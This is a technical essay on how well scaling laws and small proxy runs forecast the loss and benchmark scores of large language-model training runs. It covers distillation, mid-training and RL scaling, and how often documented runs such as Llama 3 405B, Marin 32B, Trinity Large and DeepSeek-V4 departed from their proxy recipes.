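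The teacher's size and training length affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher lowers the first term of the formula, L_T, but raises the rest because the student finds it harder to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. That point depends on the ratio of L_T to L₀, so a teacher that is too strong for a small proxy model may suit the target model well.

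The law predicted losses to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it. At a loss of 2.3 nats, 1% is 0.023 nats, about the effect of doubling compute efficiency in the earlier worked example. The formula is only an approximation, because it always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, and some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's compute or number of tokens is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always matches distillation. A benefit measured in short proxy runs may therefore shrink or disappear in a long target run. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute.

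### Should the teacher's compute count?

Busbridge and colleagues write the total compute approximately as

C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

when every cost counts and a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token to make predictions. (They use a more exact expression for small models.) The terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher, where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. They drop the second term if the developer stores the teacher's outputs for reuse, and the third if the teacher already exists.

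The choice can greatly change the total. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter student trains on 1 trillion tokens, using a 70-billion-parameter teacher that trained on 15 trillion. The table applies the invented scaling law and loss-to-task link from the first section to three totals.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 2.43 | 41% |
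| Also running the teacher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.39 | 47% |
| Also training the teacher | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2.27 | 67% |

None of these forecasts is really valid, because the curve describes ordinary training. If distillation helps, the forecast from the smallest compute total should be too low. The forecast from the largest total should be too high, since ordinary training would have used that compute better. The student's actual performance will probably fall between them, but 41% to 67% is too wide a range to be useful.

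Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the purpose of the total. A developer who already has a teacher can ignore that compute when setting a budget. A fair comparison of training methods should include it, divided among all the teacher's students and other uses. For a forecast, it's better to use the teacher's loss instead of a compute total, as the distillation law does. Ordinary proxy runs can't provide the law's extra constants, so this requires proxy runs with distillation, preferably with several teachers.

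### Mid-training

Mid-training can greatly improve performance in a subject that the developer emphasizes, such as mathematics or programming. Li and colleagues' experiments showed how much the data mixture in a final phase can change a programming score. Proxy runs that stop before this stage do not measure these gains.

One remedy is to give every proxy model the same mid-training and fit a curve to the results. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for the Delphi models, using their loss on mathematics text. For each combination of data mixture and learning rate, it fits

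L = E + A·(C/10^18)^(−α)

to models with between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP of pretraining compute. It then compares the forecasts with models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP that were not part of the fit, the larger of which is about 33 times beyond the fitted range. Interactive charts show the errors separately for each mixture and learning rate.

The design treats mid-training as part of the scaling recipe, so each curve applies only to one mixture and learning rate. If the developer finds a better mixture after the small runs, they have to fit a new curve for the forecast. C also covers only the original pretraining compute, so the forecast depends on the developer applying mid-training to the large model in the same way as to the small ones.

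Measurements at this stage can also mislead, because high-quality text on a narrow subject often contains near-copies of the same documents, and some can end up in both the training and test data. *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)* repeats the Delphi analysis after removing test documents that closely resemble training documents, using three similarity thresholds. On the original test set, the fitted loss falls more steeply at large compute, and the paper attributes this to memorization. A forecaster who doesn't remove the copies would mistake memorization for faster improvement in mathematics.

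### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the training goal is no longer just to predict existing text, the model's loss on that text becomes a poor guide to its ability to solve problems.

An accurate forecast of a base model's pretraining loss can miss large gains from later training. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2% of its actual loss. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* reports that RL on difficult mathematics problems then raised the same model's success rate on those problems from about 4% to 29%. Some of the gain may come from memorizing the problems or learning the required answer format, but the loss forecast gave no information about the gain.

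Adding RL compute to pretraining compute doesn't solve the problem, so RL needs its own curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. In the earlier worked example, 3.75% more pretraining compute would lower the target's loss by about 0.001 nats, which would hardly affect any test score.

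Khatri and colleagues propose an S-shaped one:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, and R₀ is its starting value. C is RL compute, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Experiments testing this law used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the model's success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set. The largest test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. A second test extended a fit from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. The later results closely followed both forecasts. Across three repeated runs, the fitted ceiling varied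 by about 2 percentage points either way.

Changes to the RL recipe could shift the ceiling by much more. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, which makes short tests misleading. Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 65% and needs 5,000. The fast recipe leads 43% to 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, but the slow one leads 60% to 53% after 40,000.

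These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in their final recipe, the ceiling barely moved and the changes mostly affected efficiency. The higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test but still helped Scout. Adding up gains from separate experiments would therefore overestimate the combined improvement.

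*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which the success rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the observed results very well and gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for average scores at up to twice the compute used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning were less consistent because training was noisier.

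A doubling of compute is too small to tell the two laws apart. For the slow recipe in the invented example, a straight line that matches the S-curve at its midpoint, 5,000 GPU-hours, predicts a 50.3% success rate at 10,000 GPU-hours, and the S-curve predicts 50.0%. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they predict 76% and 63%. This gap matters for frontier forecasts because RL budgets have grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

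A larger limitation is that these results don't test forecasts from small proxy runs, because the S-shaped law applies to one model and one training set, and its constants come from the early part of the same run. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with one-sixth of the RL compute, so a ceiling measured on a small model can't simply be applied to a large one. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that include model size, pretraining compute and RL data to future work. Their forecasts are also for problems similar to the training problems. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the success rate on held-out problems continued to rise.

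### When more compute no longer means a better model

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how these changes can complicate comparisons between frontier models. Each earlier GPT model used more training compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training with a smaller model instead of pretraining a larger one.

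A forecaster who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by total training compute would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be better. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in pretraining compute would have expected OpenAI to use far more compute for GPT-5 than it did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep up with that trend.

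Pretraining may still have been improving models as much as expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to eight Llama 3 models and used it to predict the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. The estimate is informal and assumes that Meta's recipe barely improved over the eight months in which it released those models. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation, since post-training could offer larger gains for the same money even if pretraining still delivered the expected ones.

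## How often do frontier runs keep the recipe of their small runs?

No one appears to have published a count of how often large training runs keep the recipe of the small runs before them. In three cases, the developer described its training in enough detail for a comparison and identified the smaller runs it had used to prepare for the large one. All three large runs departed from the earlier recipe. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but most of the causes, such as new data and new hardware, are likely to arise in any large project.

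### Nine documented runs

The comparison covers nine runs by four developers. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Marin, the open project that also released the Delphi models, trained Marin 8B and Marin 32B. Arcee AI and its partners trained Trinity Nano, Mini and Large, described by Sirovatka and colleagues. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the successor described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

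These runs are useful because their developers explained how training changed as it went on, but the runs may not be typical. The sample leaves out other major open model families, including Kimi, Qwen, GLM, Olmo and Mistral, so it can't show what open developers do on average.

Five of the nine large runs have a smaller run to compare with. Meta, Marin and Arcee used their smaller runs to prepare for Llama 3 405B, Marin 32B and Trinity Large, respectively. Trinity Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each have a smaller model in the same family, but it may not have served as a proxy. For mixture-of-experts models, the table shows tokens per active parameter.

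| Large run | Smaller runs | Data mixture | Tokenizer | Architecture | Tokens per parameter | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Models of 40M to 16B parameters | Same at first, then changed | Apparently same | Apparently same design | 39 (small runs implied 41) | Added longer context and a final change of mixture |
| Marin 32B | Marin 8B | Similar to the 8B run's longest phase, with a new final mixture | Apparently same | Changed partway through | 200 (8B: 1,600) | Fewer phases, the last one redone |
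| Trinity Large | Trinity Nano and Mini | Different | Same | Larger experts, with fewer active | 1,300 (Nano: 10,000; Mini: 3,300) | Same three data phases, in different proportions |
| Trinity Mini | Trinity Nano | Same | Same | Similar, but wider and with fewer layers | 3,300 (Nano: 10,000) | Same |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apparently same | Same | Nearly same design | 670 (Flash: 2,500) | Same order, with a longer first stage |

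Only the tokenizer seems to have stayed the same in all five comparisons. Developers have a strong reason not to change it once a run has started, because the model has learned a separate list of numbers for every token. The data mixture is much easier to change, and it differed in all three cases where the developer had used the smaller runs to prepare for the larger one. This is unfortunate for forecasters, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the data shifts the relationship between general loss and benchmark loss far more than changing the tokenizer does.

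Only Llama 3 405B has a ratio of tokens to parameters that clearly follows a rule fitted to small runs. Meta found that the best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is training compute, so the best number of parameters grows as C^0.47 and the ratio as C^0.06. At the 405B model's compute, this meant a ratio about 1.6 times that of the best model at the small runs' largest compute budget. Extrapolating the rule gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta used 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. The higher ratio is part of the scaling recipe, because the small runs determined it in advance.

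Whether a developer planned a change also matters, because a forecaster can include a planned change in the proxy runs but not one that nobody expected. The next table separates planned from unexpected changes for all nine runs, as far as the developers' descriptions allow.

| Run | Apparently planned | Unplanned, or in response to problems | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Larger batches, longer context, final change of mixture | Some of the earlier changes to the data mixture | Size and timing of the data changes |
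| Marin 8B | Adding new data as it became available | Data sources, batch size, learning-rate schedule, position settings | No settled recipe to compare with |
| Marin 32B | Final phase with better data | Stability measures, architecture, batch size, repeat of the final phase | Separate effects of the final changes |
| Trinity Nano and Mini | Three data phases, longer context | Larger batches after moving to more GPUs | Exact data mixture |
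| Trinity Large | Three data phases, longer context | Six stability changes before the final run, and more during it | Exact data mixture, separate effects of the six changes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Larger batches, longer context, switch to sparse attention | Measures against loss spikes | Exact data mixture, any proxy runs |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Longer context, learning-rate decline | No instability reported | Relation to any proxy runs |

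### Llama 3 405B

Meta's 2024 flagship model used different training settings from its proxy runs even before the data changed. Each proxy run used a fixed batch size, between 250,000 and 4 million tokens. The flagship's batch size started at 4 million tokens, doubled to 8 million after the first 252 million tokens of training, and doubled again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Meta used smaller batches early for stability and larger ones later for efficiency.

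The learning rate schedule also differed. In the proxy runs, the rate peaked between 2 × 10^-4 and 4 × 10^-4, depending on model size, and declined to a tenth of the peak. The flagship's rate peaked at 8 × 10^-5 and was set to decline to a hundredth of that. A lower peak is normal for a larger model and may have been part of Meta's scaling recipe, though Meta doesn't give the rule. The deeper decline is harder to explain this way, because the rate fell to the same fraction of its peak in all the proxy runs, whatever the model size.

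Meta then adjusted the data mixture several times during the run. It added non-English text to improve multilingual performance and mathematical text to improve reasoning. Later it added more recent web pages to update the model's knowledge, and reduced the share of text it had since judged to be lower quality. A proxy run can't include web pages that don't yet exist or correct for quality problems the developer hasn't yet noticed.

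Meta did not make these changes in response to unstable training. It saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct the run. It had many opportunities to make changes, because a run on 16,000 GPUs stops often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, including 47 it had planned for maintenance and for work such as updating the configuration or the dataset.

Near the end of training, Meta extended the context window in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. It moved to the next length only when the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could reliably find a fact hidden in a long one, so the length of each stage depended partly on how the large model responded. Finally, Meta lowered the learning rate to zero while increasing the share of very high-quality data, and averaged several checkpoints from this phase to produce the finished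 model. Meta reports that this phase used 40 million tokens, which may be a misprint because it would be fewer than three batches.

Meta also tested what a final phase could add by including the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised scores by 24.0% and 6.4%. On the flagship the improvement was negligible, which Meta attributes to the larger model's ability to reason without specific practice. Rehearsing a late stage on a small model would therefore have given a badly inflated estimate of its value for the large one. (Meta left benchmark training sets out of the final phase of the released model.)

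Meta's final data mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text. Meta doesn't give the earlier shares or say when they changed, so readers can't tell from its description how far the mixture moved.

### Marin 8B

Marin's developers started their 8-billion-parameter run without knowing the best recipe and planned to improve it as they went. They expected to add new datasets during training, but they changed much more than the data. They later divided the run into five phases, none of which they had planned.

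| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | Initial recipe, with 93% of the text from DCLM | Best public dataset at the time |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | Larger batches, higher learning rate, simpler schedule | Access to more powerful hardware |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | Falling learning rate, higher-quality data | DCLM text running low |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Learning rate raised again, switch to a dataset called Nemotron-CC | More training time became available |
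| Starling | 11.1 to 12.75 | Learning rate lowered much further, several new datasets, larger batches | Training time running out |

At the start, a forecaster would have had to anticipate both the data and the length of the run. The end of Jellyfish, at about 600 tokens per parameter, was a natural stopping point, and the model then scored 65.3% on MMLU and 50.9% on GSM8K. The developers continued to about 1,600 tokens per parameter, and the final model scored 67.6% on MMLU and 61.3% on GSM8K. The gains came from new data as well as longer training, since the final mixture had several new sources, including a set of mathematics data with material from GSM8K.

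Some of the changes corrected mistakes. During Ocelot, the developers noticed that they had been using Llama 2's settings for encoding the position of each token and switched to Llama 3's. They believe the switch caused a brief rise in the loss, but they didn't investigate further.

The run also shows that a recipe change can make test loss a misleading measure of progress. In the first phase, the learning rate alternated between long periods at its peak and short declines. The declines let the developers see how well the model would perform if they stopped training at that point. When they doubled the length of each cycle, including its decline, the loss fell on some test texts and rose on others. They traced the increases to test texts that ended with a space. The training text did not end that way, and the longer declines made the model more confident that a space wouldn't appear there.

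Something similar may have happened during Jellyfish. C4 loss rose considerably in this phase, but the resulting model performed well on benchmarks. During Starling, C4 loss fell. The developers suspect that the data's formatting matched C4's more closely in one phase than in the other, but they didn't test this. A forecaster using C4 loss to predict benchmark scores would have thought Jellyfish was making the model worse.

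The developers ran short experiments on a partly trained model to choose data for the late phases. Adding only high-quality sources, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, lowered the loss on similar text but hurt performance on benchmark tasks. The developers think these sources contain too few questions with answers, which are common on the wider web. The best mixture in these experiments was 70% ordinary training text, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions and answers.

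### Marin 32B

For the next model, with 32 billion parameters, the developers deliberately reused what had worked. Marin's history of this run describes it as largely a scale-up of the 8B recipe, with the same main data sources and optimizer but a lower peak learning rate. The run took 192,000 steps and used 6.4 trillion tokens.

For the first 70,000 steps, training mostly went as expected, but the loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model. At about 56,000 steps, the developers tightened the limit on the size of each update. When that didn't help, they began shrinking updates that were unusually large compared with recent ones, and then skipping such updates altogether. They also accidentally switched off one of these protections for several thousand steps. The measures may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them, and by 80,000 steps the run was no longer usable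 as it was.

The developers first tried two fixes without changing the architecture. They rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates from the last good checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. They also replaced the AdamW optimizer with Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb. They then added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that attention layers compare to measure the relevance of earlier tokens, and continued training the modified model from the parameters at step 80,000. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

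The developers had considered using QK-Norm from the start but decided against it because the 8B model and a 70B trial run had both been stable without it. The trial run was larger than the target model but still did not reveal the instability, perhaps because it was too short or used different settings.

At 160,000 steps, the developers began a final phase with a falling learning rate and a mixture of 70% ordinary text and 30% higher-quality text, as in the 8B run. The finished model did well on most benchmarks but scored about 22 points lower on GSM8K than the weakest comparable model. The cause was contamination from a cached copy of a mathematics dataset that contained GSM8K's test questions. Contamination usually raises a score, but these copies were formatted differently from the standard test, and the model had apparently learned their format so well that it did worse on the standard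 version.

A separate fault affected the order of the training text. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted abruptly to a new level while the loss on test text stayed the same. The developers concluded that their shuffling method had placed similar documents close together.

They went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final phase with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data, adding a set of Python code partway through. The two versions make an unusually clean comparison because they share the first 83% of training and the same learning-rate schedule.

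| Benchmark | First final phase | Repeated final phase |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The average rose by about 2 points, but GSM8K and HumanEval each rose by more than 13. A forecast based only on compute and the first five-sixths of the run could therefore have been reasonably accurate for the average but very inaccurate for programming. The developers changed the shuffling and the data together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

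### Why recipes change

The most predictable cause is that developers keep working on data while other parts of the project go ahead. The Trinity team trained its tokenizer mainly on the text for Nano and Mini because the multilingual collection for Trinity Large wasn't ready. The final mixture for Large aimed to cover 14 languages besides English, and the tokenizer represents them less well than it would have if that text had been available. The tokenizer's efficiency therefore changed between the small models and Large, even though they all used the same tokenizer.

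Instability is harder to anticipate because it may not appear in small models. In the first attempts to train Trinity Large, the loss fell normally at first. The router then sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly, until some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving. The team tried a lower learning rate and two smaller adjustments, each of which only delayed the problem. With little time left, it decided on six changes at once:

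- a new method for balancing the load between experts
- 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers in many of the calculations
- a penalty, called z-loss, that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large
- a second penalty for uneven use of experts within a single text
- six ordinary dense layers at the start of the model instead of three
- a restriction that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence

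The next run was stable, but nobody knows which changes were responsible. A bug initially prevented z-loss from having any effect. The team had to introduce it properly during training, at a hundredth of the planned strength, because larger values destabilized the model.

Nano and Mini couldn't have fully tested the router for Trinity Large, because they sent each token to 8 of 128 experts (about 6%), while Trinity Large used 4 of 256 (about 1.6%). The team chose larger experts, with fewer active for each token, partly to train faster. Because the team changed the design and the scale together, the failed runs don't show which change caused the instability.

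DeepSeek had similar trouble training both V4 models. Returning to an earlier checkpoint got a run past a loss spike but didn't prevent the next one. DeepSeek linked the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which routing seemed to make worse. It limited those values directly and also used *anticipatory routing*, which chooses experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. An automatic system turns anticipatory routing on after a spike and off again after a certain period.

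This makes it less clear what counts as a fixed recipe. A developer could include such a rule in the scaling recipe and apply it in every proxy run. But if small models never have loss spikes, the rule would never take effect in those runs, and the developer couldn't use them to measure how it affects training cost or loss. DeepSeek says the rule doesn't harm performance.

Hardware and schedules cause other changes. Marin 32B's developers cut its batch size slightly for about 2,500 steps because they had three groups of processors instead of four, and the original batch didn't divide evenly by three. Arcee doubled the batch size for Nano and Mini when it moved them to 512 GPUs, and increased Trinity Large's by a third after 4.9 trillion tokens to speed up training. Marin 8B trained much longer than it might have simply because the processors remained available.

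Developers may also find an improvement mid-run that seems too good to save for the next model. The Trinity Large team developed a better way to mix documents within each batch, which in a small experiment reduced the unevenness between parts of a batch by 46% and lowered the loss. The team introduced it just before the last of the run's three data phases. Because the data mixture changed at nearly the same time, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes on the large model's loss.

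These causes can bias a forecast in different directions. Better data and shuffling should make the model exceed an old forecast. Emergency stability measures may reduce performance, but often the run would have failed without them. Extrapolating a scaling law from successful small runs assumes that the large run will train normally, and Marin 32B and Trinity Large did so only after their recipes changed.

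### Runs that stayed closer to a plan

Some developers keep the recipe fixed. Delphi's developers did so because they built those models to study scaling. Among the nine runs here, Trinity Nano and Mini come closest to sharing a recipe, with the same 10 trillion tokens, tokenizer and number of experts. But Nano has 56 layers and Mini has 32, because the team wanted to test whether a very deep small model would perform well. A curve through the two would therefore mix the effects of size and shape.

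DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash also had largely the same training setup. Both started with short texts and ordinary attention, then moved to longer texts and sparse attention, in which each token looks at only a selection of the earlier text. V4-Pro spent longer on the first stage, had a slightly different design in its first two layers and used a lower learning rate. DeepSeek planned these stages, so a developer could in principle rehearse them in proxy runs. But V4-Flash had about a quarter as many active parameters as V4-Pro and trained on nearly as many tokens, which is a lot of compute for a proxy run, if DeepSeek used it as one.

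DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the steadiest run of the nine. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens without instability and kept the batch size at 100.6 million tokens throughout. The learning rate stayed constant until 28 trillion tokens, declined until 40 trillion and then stayed at its lower value. DeepSeek describes only one other change, an increase in text length from 64,000 to 1 million tokens after 34 trillion training tokens.

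A training run can be uneventful and still use a very different recipe from the runs before it. V4-Flash started with texts of 4,000 tokens, ordinary attention and small batches, and trained on 32 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash, whose training was uneventful, used sparse attention and texts of 64,000 tokens from the beginning, and its training data included images. A forecast of V4.1-Flash based on V4-Flash would have had to account for several recipe changes.

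Marin's developers say they would like to complete a clean run, but they expect their first model at each new size to need changes partway through. This suggests that developers are most likely to keep a recipe fixed at a scale where they already have experience. Frontier developers train at or near the largest scale they have tried, so they may need to improvise more often. The evidence for this is thin, since Meta's much larger run needed no emergency changes and Marin's smaller one did.

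### What closed developers don't disclose

König and colleagues point out that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the parameter count secret. Developers of open-weight models often don't disclose the data mixture. Fully documented runs are therefore rare, and the available details are scattered across technical reports and leaderboards.

For most frontier models, outsiders can't see the recipe of either the proxy runs or the target run. OpenAI, for example, has said that it trained GPT-4 and its smaller predecessors with the same methodology. This could mean that every ingredient stayed the same or only that the general procedure did, and OpenAI hasn't released the details that would settle the question.

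Some indirect evidence about closed developers comes from Wang and colleagues, who write that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small proxy models to choose pretraining data, and that developers normally retune the training settings for the full-scale run. If so, the settings of the small runs and the large run often differ by design. But the runs used to choose data may not be the ones used for the capability forecast, so this doesn't show how often a company changes the data or architecture after making its forecast.

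Closed developers might keep their recipes more stable than the open ones described here, because they have more experience and can afford larger trial runs. But they also have more researchers producing improvements, and competition gives them a reason to adopt those improvements quickly. Without records of their training runs, there's no way to tell which effect is stronger.

Published reports also tend to describe the run that succeeded. Sirovatka and colleagues say in their summary that all three Trinity models finished training without a loss spike. They mention the unstable first attempts at Trinity Large when they explain its architecture, but describe them fully only near the end. A developer who left out the failures would appear to have followed one stable recipe from the beginning. Marin, unusually, published its code, data and training curves during the work, so its runs may show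 more recipe changes partly because outsiders can see more of what happened.

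## How accurate have forecasts been with and without recipe changes?

When developers keep the recipe fixed, they can usually predict the loss of a large run to within about 1%. Test scores are harder to predict, and some fixed-recipe forecasts have missed them by around seven percentage points. Forecasts across a documented recipe change are rarer. The best-known forecast of this kind, for Llama 3 405B, came close to the actual score, but it covered only one benchmark.

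The table compares five forecasts whose target runs have finished. A preregistered forecast is one that the developer published before the target run ended.

| Target | Small runs | Target compute ÷ largest small run | Recipe | Preregistered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B (2026) | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 333 | Fixed | Yes | Loss within 0.2% |
| Two OLMo models, 7B and 13B (2024) | 190M to 1.3B parameters | About 80 and 190 | Fixed until annealing | No | Within 2 points on four tasks, off by 6.9 on average on four others |
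| GPT-4 (2023) | Not disclosed | About 10,000 for loss, 1,000 for a programming test | "Same methodology" | No | Accurate according to OpenAI, which gives no error |
| DeepSeek 67B (2024) | 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP | About 2,700 | Apparently almost fixed | No | Close to the fitted curve |
| Llama 3 405B on ARC-Challenge (2024) | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, plus Llama 2 models | 3,800 | Changed | No | Forecast slightly low |

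### Delphi's loss forecast

Delphi is the cleanest example, because Marin built the whole suite around one scaling recipe. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin reports that the model's final loss was within 0.2% of the preregistered forecast, which used 1/300 of the run's compute.

Marin lists the same tokenizer, optimizer and type of architecture for this model and for a 6.7-billion-parameter model at the top of the fitting range. Both runs raised the learning rate over the first 10% of training and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. The larger model has 51 layers instead of 33 and a different peak learning rate, but both differences follow the scaling recipe.

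For the largest run, with a loss of about 2.3 nats, an error of 0.2% is about 0.005 nats. Marin's forecasts for the other large Delphi runs seem to have been less accurate. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared forecasting methods on seven Delphi runs above the fitting range: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. Marin's forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.018 nats across the seven. If the error on the largest run was 0.005, the errors on the other six averaged about 0.020, even though those runs were much closer in scale to the small runs. This assumes that both reported errors refer to the same forecast and the same measure of loss. If so, the accuracy at 10^23 FLOP was probably partly luck.

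An average error of 0.018 nats is still small, but it is nearly as large as the effect of doubling compute efficiency in the earlier worked example. So even with a fixed recipe, a forecast can be off by about as much as if the developer had ignored a substantial recipe improvement.

The fitting method made a larger difference. Li and Liu also fitted the standard law in model size and training tokens to Delphi's 81 smaller runs. The law's mean error on the same seven large runs was 0.149 nats, about eight times Marin's. This may be because the smaller runs cover a wide range of training lengths. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, trained on only about one token per parameter, and a single formula has to fit both such runs and those closer to the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

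Li and Liu got their best result by correcting the standard law with TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts missing values in a table from examples, in this case records of finished training runs. This method halved Marin's average error, to 0.009 nats, but its error on the largest run was 0.032 nats. Li and Liu tested it after all seven runs had finished, so it was easier for them than for Marin to settle on a method that worked.

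A common way of fitting scaling laws can also introduce error even when the data has no noise. Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that the parabola method Meta used to choose the size of Llama 3 405B gives biased estimates of the best model size. They estimate that the bias made Meta's model too small, by an amount corresponding to 6.5% of its training budget. In the worked example, losing that much compute would raise the target's loss by less than 0.002 nats, so this bias matters more for planning a training budget than for forecasting capabilities.

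Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. It extrapolated the models' answer-choice probabilities for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte for tests that require a written answer. marin-community's model description does not report the errors of these forecasts. The link from loss to task scores also came from outside models, so only the loss forecast had a fixed recipe. The 0.2% result therefore does not show that the score forecasts were equally good.

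### Fixed-recipe forecasts of test scores

The clearest evidence on test scores comes from Bhagia and colleagues, who trained a "ladder" of small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each at several training lengths. They used it to forecast the scores of two OLMo models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two targets. The small and large models had the same data and architecture, and they measured the targets before annealing.

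On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four tasks also varied more between neighboring checkpoints of the same run, so some of the error came from variation that a better scaling law could not have removed. A five-point miss on such a task is therefore weak evidence of a recipe change.

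Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for over-trained models were likewise far more accurate for loss than for individual tasks.

OpenAI's 2023 forecasts for GPT-4 extrapolated further. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with about 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, using models trained with about 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI says it recorded the HumanEval forecast before training finished, but it published both forecasts only after releasing the model.

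For HumanEval, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for one group and described that forecast as very accurate. It said the forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI also gave an example of a task with no steady trend, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the old trend would have given a badly wrong forecast.

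GPT-4 may not belong with the fixed-recipe cases, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how closely the recipes for its smaller runs matched GPT-4's. The result shows only that some version of OpenAI's method extrapolated well.

In 2024, DeepSeek fitted a loss curve to training runs of between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used it to forecast the loss of its 67-billion-parameter model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. The model's actual loss, in bits per byte, was close to the forecast. Its recipe probably differed little from that of the small runs, although it used a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model did not.

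It is less clear whether the data stayed the same. DeepSeek's team was improving its dataset during the project and fitted separate scaling laws to an earlier and a later version. The best split of compute between model size and training data differed for the two versions. The team could therefore refit its law when the data changed, but this doesn't show that a law fitted to old data predicts results on new data. DeepSeek also published its comparison of forecast and result after training the model.

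### Why Llama 3's forecast may have held up

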